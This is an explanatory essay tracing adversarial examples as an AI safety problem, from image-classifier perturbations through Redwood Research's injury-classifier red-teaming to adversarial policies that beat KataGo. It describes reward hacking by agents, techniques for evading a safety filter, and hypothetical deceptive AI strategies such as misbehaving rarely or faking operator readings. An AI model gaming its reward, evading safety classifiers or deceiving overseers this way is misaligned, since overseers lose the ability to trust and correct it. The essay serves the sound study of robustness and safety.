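# Adversarial examples as an AI safety problem, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to 2026

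## How a fault in image classifiers became a safety problem, 2013 to 2021

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning system fail. In the best-known examples, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, causing an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) to misidentify, often with high confidence, an object it had named correctly. The term also covers inputs that look nothing like ordinary ones, such as a spam message written from scratch to get past a filter.

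Engineers usually judge a classifier by its average-case performance, meaning how well it does on typical inputs. Adversarial examples concern its worst-case performance, meaning how it does on the inputs it handles worst, which can be far lower. Computer-vision researchers drew attention to this gap in 2013. Over the next eight years, people worried about the safety of advanced AI took it up because training one AI system to get a high score from another pushes the first towards inputs that the second gets wrong, even when no hacker is involved. Since then, researchers have disagreed about whether better accuracy, greater capability or training on known attacks closes the gap.

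### Many tiny changes, one large one

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took a picture and a wrong label of their own choosing, and searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network output that label. Most later work fixes a budget instead. Given a classifier *f* and a picture *x* that it classifies correctly, find a perturbation *d* such that

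*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. Under the "max norm", a common choice, ‖*d*‖ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

Researchers had tended to assume that for a small enough ε no such *d* exists, since a tiny change to a photograph does not change what it shows. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". Random noise is far less harmful. A classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable to people, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered pictures also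 fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different pictures, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the result "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture. The method uses a single calculation to find whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the network's error, then moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed in the direction that increases the error.

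Why should so little do so much? The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave needs only arithmetic. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding *d* changes the score by the weighted sum of the changes, and the attacker gets the most from the budget by giving each change the same sign as its weight, so that every contribution pushes the same way. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. Take ε = 0.007 and, for illustration, *m* = 0.01:

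0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

Each pixel value contributes only 0.00007 to the score, but there are a great many of them. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities by the usual exponential rule, an extra 10.5 for one class multiplies its odds against any other by more than 30,000. If the same changes had random signs, most would cancel, and with all weights of size 0.01 the score would typically move by about 0.03. The ratio of the chosen changes' effect to the random changes' effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so testing on noisy pictures can miss the problem.

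Designers build neural networks to behave much like weighted sums because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their crude attack as evidence that this behavior makes networks vulnerable. With a larger limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of that type misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits.

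Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a rival explanation: pictures contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, and a classifier trained only for accuracy relies on them, so a small change that makes these patterns match a different label also changes the classifier's answer. They trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people because only the invisible patterns matched them, and it still classified ordinary pictures well. This explanation probably does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights, and Ilyas and colleagues also left room for other causes. But if they are even partly right, training for average accuracy is one cause of classifiers' failures on worst-case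 inputs.

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which the model fails and training it on them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and attacked digits equal weight in training, and regenerated the attacks as the network changed. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the noise. The improvement from adversarial training was still incomplete. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes on attacked digits was 81.4%, and the researchers tested it with the same kind of attack that they had trained it on.

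### Where "Concrete Problems" puts adversarial examples

The link to AI safety came with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They thought public debate dwelt too much on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they wanted problems that people could run experiments on immediately. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from the poor design of real-world AI systems.

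"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents into five problems by what had gone wrong, with an office-cleaning robot as the running example. Two of the problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the faster route (negative side effects), or it may disable its own vision because it is rewarded for finding no mess. The second case is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a reward function in a way its designer did not intend. The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to rule on each object. The last two problems come from how the robot learns, even when the objective is right. It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out mopping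 strategies (safe exploration), or it may take habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The factory case involves distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, in "Abstract Rewards", one of six causes, and "Counterexample Resistance", one of ten possible remedies. They don't appear in the section on distributional shift, where a reader who knows about the panda would look for them. That section is about cases like a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and is confidently wrong on noisy ones. Attacks by outsiders are not among the paper's five problems either, though it lists security as a related problem, alongside privacy and fairness.

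"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking rather than distributional shift. This placement makes sense because an agent that hacks its reward chooses the input, whereas under distributional shift the input differs from the training data without anyone choosing it.

### An attack with no attacker

The entry on abstract rewards is three sentences long. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

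1. A useful reward has to refer to something abstract. "The office is clean" is not a sensor reading.
2. Designers cannot write such a concept down as a rule, so they will probably have to train a model to recognise it. This is a reward model: a trained model whose scores serve as the reward in training another model.
3. A trained model has inputs that it scores wrongly, and the results on images suggest that these can be plentiful even when ordinary tests go well.
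4. Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest. A situation that the reward model badly overrates is, by the only measure the agent has, an excellent result.

So the agent acts as the attacker, without malice and without any human wanting the system to fail. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the agent as having an "adversarial relationship" with its reward function, and a lopsided one, because the agent explores while the reward function is static and cannot respond.

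A reward model's average accuracy is poor protection when an agent searches for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose, for illustration, that the model badly overrates one plan in 100,000. An evaluator who checks 1,000 random plans has a 99% chance of finding none of the overrated ones. An agent that compares a million plans will come across about ten. Because it picks the plan with the top score, it will probably choose one of them, and comparing more plans raises that probability.

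In 2016 it was reasonable to expect that complicated rewards would need learned models, but the claim that those models would share the faults of image classifiers was an extrapolation. The weakest part of the argument was how an agent would find its reward model's errors. Someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel of a photograph separately and calculate which direction to change it. A cleaning robot can only move objects and observe the resulting score, and it may never be able to produce the situations that its reward model misjudges most. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was accordingly cautious, saying that learned rewards "may be vulnerable", and it reported no experiment in which an agent exploited one. Much of the direct evidence that models exploit learned evaluators came later, from language models.

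"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes counterexample resistance, which borrows adversarial training from the image literature. But adversarial counterexamples are just one form of reward hacking, so the paper cautions that resisting them "can only address a subset of these potential problems", a caveat that later discussion has sometimes dropped. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and even a perfect mess detector would correctly find no mess in the black image. A robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain without any neural network making a mistake. In both cases the designer chose the wrong thing to measure, so measuring it more robustly does not help.

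"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also made a more ambitious proposal, to turn the reward function into an agent. This agent would search for situations that the system rates highly and a human rates low. The approach is close to adversarial training for the reward function, and it has a demanding requirement that the checking agent be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

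### DeepMind separates the two ideas

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, turned several of these problems into tests. Each test is a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the designers wanted. A failure is a robustness problem if the reward and performance functions agree, and a specification problem if they differ.

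"AI Safety Gridworlds" treats reward hacking, which it calls reward gaming, as a specification problem. In one of its environments, a boat can collect points by moving back and forth over a single tile instead of going round the track. In another, an agent meant to water tomatoes can put a bucket over its head so that every plant looks watered. The paper treats adversaries as a robustness problem and tests for it with "friend or foe", in which the agent opens one of two boxes. In the foe's room, an opponent guesses the agent's choice and hides the prize in the box the agent is less likely to open, so the agent has to choose unpredictably. The paper mentions adversarial examples only in its survey of research related to the adversaries problem.

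The ideas that "Concrete Problems" had joined were thus separated again, which affected priorities. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to become more robust, because robustness earns it more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They suggest that specification should therefore come first. This is sensible when the agent faces an opponent who hides prizes, but not when the reward model itself is brittle, because the agent then gains from the brittleness and has no incentive to correct it. An adversarial example for a reward model is both a robustness failure in that model and a specification failure for the agent it trains. Leike and colleagues come close to this point when they warn that agents can still game a learned reward that is slightly wrong where it had too little feedback.

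### Why bother with invisible changes?

Research on image attacks had meanwhile become large and rather narrow. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty defence papers that assumed an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small norm. The group, which included Ian Goodfellow of the panda paper, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate visible changes. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, an attacker can knock the sign over, which the car must be able to handle in any case because signs blow down in the wind.

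Gilmer and colleagues supported this with a small experiment, in which resistance to one kind of attack gave very little protection against another. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time had survived every attack that kept the change to each pixel within a set limit. When the attacker could change the background pixels freely while leaving the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a random line across the digit worked, after a median of six attempts.

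They also warn against treating a low error rate as evidence of safety. Gilmer and other researchers had earlier found that, on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in a hundred million random test cases. No one has shown that error rate and vulnerability to an adversary are as tightly related for photographs, but the result shows that a model's worst case can be far worse than its average.

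The objection removes most of the reason to think that the bounded formula describes a real danger. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score. But the argument about learned rewards never depended on invisible changes, since a cleaning robot has no reason to keep its surroundings close to some natural photograph. The paper by Gilmer and colleagues was also closer to the safety agenda than most of the papers it criticised. It defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and calls the whole subject an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. "Concrete Problems" had listed Goodhart's law as another cause of reward hacking.

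### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, largely accepts the objection. Carlini had helped to break many of the published defences. The paper divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers matters such as cybersecurity around AI systems. Under robustness, it cites the 2018 critique and advises researchers not to focus too heavily on small-norm perturbations. Attacks may be plainly visible, since a malicious program can evade a detector without resembling any harmless one, and they may be of a kind the defender did not foresee. However, many real attackers can only submit inputs and see outputs, without inspecting the network. If they get only a few tries, a practical defence may be possible.

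The agenda also links adversarial attacks to rare events. Stop signs appear tilted, half hidden, printed on shirts, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand without anyone trying to fool a car. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also do better in the worst situations that arise by chance. If so, adversarial examples would be a useful test even where no adversary exists. The digit experiment is a reason for caution, because a defence failed there as soon as the type of attack changed.

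They return to the argument from reward hacking in their section on alignment, where they discuss proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people actually want. Optimisers game proxies, as in the story of a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, only for people to breed cobras to collect it. They then describe a neural network that defines a learned utility function and a second network that has to maximise it. The second network has an incentive to find and exploit any errors in the function, "similar to adversarial examples". They conclude that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness, and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

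This repeats the "Abstract Rewards" argument, and Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both agendas, so it should count more as a restatement than as independent support. Adversarial robustness had become more prominent, however. In 2016 adversarial examples were one item in a list of causes, and outside attackers were a matter for the neighbouring field of security. By 2021 robustness to adversaries was half of the first of four problems, and it covered both human attackers and optimising agents.

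Hendrycks and colleagues also made a stronger claim, treating robustness to optimisers as the same thing as adversarial robustness. Amodei and colleagues had said that resisting counterexamples deals with only a subset of reward hacking. The older claim is more defensible, because a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and a better mess detector would not prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on robustness alone, however. They also call for monitoring to catch agents that game human approval, and for work on whether the proxies express the right values.

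Both agendas suggest trying adversarial training, though Hendrycks and colleagues concede that defences were "struggling to keep pace with attacks". Neither tested whether such training could reduce a model's worst-case failures to near zero. Redwood Research set out to test this with a text classifier.

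## Redwood Research's attempt at a classifier that never fails, 2019 to 2022

The case for using adversarial training on dangerous AI systems, rather than on image classifiers, comes largely from Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems". In his essay "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), he discussed systems that do well on average but act disastrously on some rare input. He proposed training a second model, an adversary, to search for such inputs, and penalising the first model for each one. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He explained that the aim is to rule out behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge, and that honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful are acceptable.

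In some settings average performance is enough. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can let a system err, collect the new data and retrain it. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions, a single bad one costs at most ρ, and developers need *k* decisions' worth of time to retrain. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, of roughly

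ρ × *k* × √*T*.

The loss per decision is then ρ*k*/√*T*, which after a million decisions is a thousandth of ρ*k*. Christiano concedes that the mathematics behind this bound covers only simpler models, and that extending it to neural networks requires a heuristic argument. The bound is also useless when ρ is enormous, because if one decision can cause an irreversible catastrophe, there is no chance to retrain afterwards.

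Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) addressed that second kind of setting in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. High-stakes reliability means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in use while still doing the task well. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one, but can check only tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the system may produce hundreds of millions in use.

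An adversary may also be unable to construct the dangerous input. Hubinger discusses a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. Relaxed adversarial training would let the adversary describe the input ("an input that contains the factors") instead of constructing it, and would penalise the model if it would probably misbehave on such an input. Redwood left this method for later and worked with actual sentences.

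### The injury filter

Christiano proposed the project to Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California. The task was to continue a story without introducing an injury. A language model, the generator, took three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and if the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, even if the text only implied it. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier passed as safe.

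Redwood chose injuries because contractors could recognise them without special training, while no program could check for them automatically. This made the task more like the real problem, but it also made attacks expensive. The team tried to train a language model to write the attacks, rewarding it for snippets on which two classifiers gave very different answers. The snippets lacked variety, and often they were harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged them. A model that could reliably tell which snippets described injuries would have shown which classifier was wrong, but it would also have been a better classifier than the one under attack.

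So people did most of the work. The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far:

- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand, watching the classifier's score as they typed. This produced 1,492 training examples, some of them harmless on a second look.
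- GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, paraphrased the successful attacks. The team kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled them, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote existing violent snippets with the help of a tool, adding 4,904 examples. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

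In one attack on an early classifier, the original text had a character who expected to search "over a hundred bodies" in a building, and the classifier scored it at 0.67. After 22 minutes of substitutions with the tool, the text described the bodies as mummified and rotting and the building as a maze, and the score had fallen to 0.0026.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to break. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the training probably did not create many new weaknesses.

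The remaining failures also looked milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that got past the original classifier implied that a character had just lost his only hand, while the worst that got past the final one had a dead woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he had died too. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and only one person rated it, and the next attacks by Redwood's own staff suggested the opposite.

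### Two misses in 100,033

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The last column in the table gives an estimate of how often the whole system, generator and filter together, would still output text containing an injury.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
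|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With contractors' attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The original classifier, trained without any of the three rounds of attack data, was already about as good as the later ones. Most of the reliability came from the threshold. The team rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which discarded more than half of what the generator proposed. This barely affected quality as judged by raters, who preferred the filtered sentences 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

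That favorable tradeoff may be specific to stories, which can continue in many acceptable ways. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Daniel Filan compared the task with winning a game of Go, where few moves are good enough. Ziegler agreed that such a cautious filter would probably reduce performance much more on a task like that.

The last column needs a correction because the generator tries again whenever the classifier rejects a continuation, so the classifier has many chances to make a mistake on a violent story. Let *a* be the chance that the classifier accepts a single continuation of a given story, and *m* the chance that a single continuation describes an injury and the classifier wrongly accepts it. The chance that the system's final output describes an injury is *m*/*a*. If *m* is one in 100,000 and *a* is one in 20, the system fails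 on that story once in 5,000 outputs.

The test cannot rank the four classifiers, and it could have failed to detect even a tenfold improvement from adversarial training. Two misses in 100,033 snippets give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7 misses per 100,000, and three misses give about 0.6 to 9. A classifier that averages two misses per test will, by chance, have three or more in about a third of tests.

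The labels were not precise enough either. The two people who labelled each snippet disagreed on 391 of them, far more than the handful of misses, and a third person decided those cases. The misses in the table come from four snippets, because several classifiers missed the same ones. Redwood's researchers judged only one of the four clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it.

Showing by sampling that a failure rate is very low soon becomes unaffordable. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million samples without a failure, enough to bring that chance down to 5% when *p* is exactly one in a million. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 snippets at around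 $10,000, so labelling three million at that rate would have cost about $1 million.

Even a clean record gives limited comfort when a system's use far exceeds its testing. Hubinger's simple model makes this exact. Suppose that every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, and that the system then behaves acceptably *n* times. The chance of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

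After 100,000 tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next 100 million uses would be 99.9%. The starting assumption behind this figure is pessimistic for a well-made system, but how the number of tests (*n*) compares with the number of uses (*m*) matters under any reasonable assumption.

Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements loosely match two ways a deceptive AI system might misbehave. It could wait for an unmistakable sign that training was over, which the attacks on unusual inputs are meant to imitate. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably miss it, and rely on having many more chances once it was in use. Only measuring very low failure rates on ordinary inputs would expose this second strategy.

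Later work has tried to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure. The Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), treats a red team (people or programs that attack a system to find its faults) as a random process *D* for producing inputs. The quantity to estimate is

P_*D*[*C*(*M*(*x*))],

the probability that the output *M*(*x*) of the model on such an input is catastrophic, as judged by a test *C*. That probability can be above zero even if the red team has never found a failure. Since a count of zero cannot distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, the estimate has to draw on something besides the count, such as the structure of the model.

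Ziegler and colleagues had suggested a related idea, estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If one input in ten passes a first level of danger, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six levels, the final event has a probability of one in a million, yet each stage needs only a modest number of samples. This would help where a program can check for failure. In the injury task, a person would have to confirm after each change to a snippet that it still contained an injury, so the labelling work would remain. Both methods also produce estimates for only one source of inputs. An attacker with a new trick is a different source, so even an excellent estimate for the old one may not apply.

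### Redwood revises its account

Redwood's first announcement, in May 2022, presented the project as progress. In September, the team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the announcement's tone had been "too positive" and that the result fell well short of the original goal, which was a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

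The clearest evidence came from a new attack. A member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a continuation in which a man gives advice about patrol vehicles and night-time spying before his eyes explode "and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. Ziegler and colleagues report a similar sentence, about an exploding heart, that took about an hour. The contractors' average of 26 minutes was for finding mostly borderline failures, so it didn't show whether blatant ones remained.

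Redwood Research also found that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial data. With the threshold at 50%, where a classifier picks the more likely label, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although most of the rewrites in its training data were labelled injurious. It could still reject many of them at the very strict threshold, where even a low predicted probability of injury was enough for rejection. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the contractors' style and assigning that style a higher probability of injury, without becoming more robust elsewhere. If so, the doubled attack times overstate the gain in robustness.

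The team first blamed its own instructions to contractors, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. This led contractors towards cases that barely counted as injuries. In a typical one, a character remarks that someone "made it look so damned easy yesterday", just after the story has described a throat-slitting. Training on such hints did little to prepare the classifier for explicit injuries such as exploding eyes. The team had also updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. Frequent retraining would have blocked that trick and forced them to look for others.

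The task itself posed a deeper difficulty, because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding a sentence, and a bigger model would understand more. Redwood calls this a failure of capability, as opposed to a failure of intent, in which a system understands what people want and competently does something else. Christiano had made much the same distinction in 2018 and thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate capability failures in the worst case, but the project he later proposed ended up testing mostly capability failures.

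When a reader asked GPT-3 to go through the exploding-eyes passage step by step, it found the violence. This is weak evidence that a more capable model would have solved the problem, because the attacker had tuned the passage against a different model. A fair test would have attacked GPT-3 with the same tools. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to leave the basic situation much the same, since even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

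Redwood wanted future work to use tasks in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. Its example was an AI system that hacks its own data centre and feeds the operators false readings. A system cannot do that by accident, so it should find the catastrophe easy to avoid if it has the right incentives. This is a reasonable hope about the system being trained, but it doesn't make the adversary's job easier and may make it harder. A model that can fake readings might also be able to behave well until it sees something like the factors of RSA-2048.

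Redwood did not consider the project a proper negative result, because poor choices in training could explain the failure. Critics from machine learning thought the outcome had been predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade on failed defences for image classifiers, and in early 2023 the best-defended classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, still labelled fewer than half of the pictures correctly when attacked with barely visible changes. Other researchers had also already used people to find failures in text models. One critic conceded that Redwood had not simply repeated that work, because it had started with an easier task, which allowed higher reliability, and had pursued it more thoroughly. Defenders replied that Redwood also had a different goal, to eliminate only the failures that did not come from the model's lack of understanding. One person beat a sentiment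 classifier from Meta by hand in about ten minutes but needed the rewriting tool to beat Redwood's classifier.

The critics were right about the odds of success, and their point is stronger because Redwood's task was a relatively easy one. An image classifier has to name every picture correctly, whereas Redwood's filter could discard more than half of the sentences with almost no loss of quality, and it still let through a sentence that blatantly described a death. But the classifier was small and had seen few severe attacks, so the project is weak evidence about what larger models and better attacks could achieve. Redwood could have tested its explanation directly by repeating the project with severe examples and frequent retraining, but it moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, where it could learn faster.

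## Attacks on superhuman Go programs, 2022 to 2026

Redwood's filter was a small model, and some of its failures came from poor language comprehension. Adversarial failures might still disappear once a system is far better than people at its task. Planning ahead might also let a system catch its own mistakes. Researchers could test both ideas on Go programs, which had outplayed the best professionals for years and chose each move by searching through possible continuations.

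Tseng, McLean and colleagues argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that Go should also favour the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel. Go programs learn from games against an opponent that plays to win. A program also need not give up ordinary strength to become robust, since both mean winning games.

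### How a Go program learns and searches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. Wu explains how it works in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). For any position, a neural network estimates how plausible each next move is and how likely each player is to win. A search then uses these estimates to try a plausible move, then a plausible reply, and evaluates the resulting position, adding one position at a time to a tree. The number of positions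 it examines before each move is its number of visits. With no search, KataGo chooses moves using only the network's plausibility estimates.

On KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + α × *p*(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimate for the positions already examined after *c*, *p*(*c*) is the probability that the network gives the move, *n*(*c*) is the number of positions examined after it, *N* is the number examined from the current position onwards, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns the search does the same from the opponent's side. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the search has examined less. Because of the square root, a hundred times as much search makes the second term only ten times as large for a move that is still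 unexamined. The estimates in *V* come from the same network, so if they are wrong for a whole family of positions, averaging them does not help much until the search reaches the point where stones are captured.

KataGo learns by playing against itself using search. Its network then learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. An idealised form of this process arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so self-play resembles built-in adversarial training. In practice, KataGo only faces opponents that play much as it does.

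### An opponent trained for one victim

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one opponent, called the victim, by exploiting its errors using only legal moves. The victim here was a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time. The researchers could give that network any position and read its estimates, but they could not see its weights.

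The adversary started from random weights and learned much like KataGo, except that it played against the victim instead of itself and learned only from its own turns, so that it would not imitate the victim. When its search reached the victim's turn, it sampled a move from the victim's network to predict what KataGo would probably play. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so the researchers began with an early, weak version, switched to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and finally increased the victim's search in steps.

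In the first exploit, the adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few stones through the territory KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

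Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won those games. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, or unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games leave dead stones on the board, so a few of the adversary's were enough to cancel KataGo's territory. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules among others, received the rules as an input, and had its settings for human-style passing switched off. This answers the charge of unfairness, but the exploit is still weak evidence of a deeper fault. It also quickly became less effective as KataGo searched more. When KataGo used only eight visits, the standard form of the adversary won 15% of games.

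The researchers then closed the loophole by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as before, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. So the researchers repeated the whole attack on the patched program.

### The ring

The second adversary found something much more serious, now known as the cyclic attack. A typical game goes like this:

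1. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, taking away its liberties. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties of its own.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere. Its network usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the end.
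5. The adversary fills the ring's last liberty and removes all of it.

In six sample games on the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary beat the patched program, which played without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points on a 361-point board.

In the interview, Wu explains the networks' mistake in terms of how players judge whether a group is safe. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, can survive for good because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Some eyes are false, and a common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network probably applies what it learned from ordinary groups to a case where it does not hold. Wu adds that people are not entirely sure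 why networks make this mistake.

Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games against the adversary. With 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. The unpatched version lost 97.3% with the same number of visits, 82% with a million and 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions reduced the adversary's win rate by only about a quarter.

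The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle shows that the adversary is exploiting a weakness in KataGo, because a program that had learned better Go than KataGo would not lose to amateurs. The adversary's training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, but that alone would not show an exploit, since a better training method might in principle produce a stronger player with the same amount of computing. The cycle is also evidence against an earlier argument that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players in games like Go.

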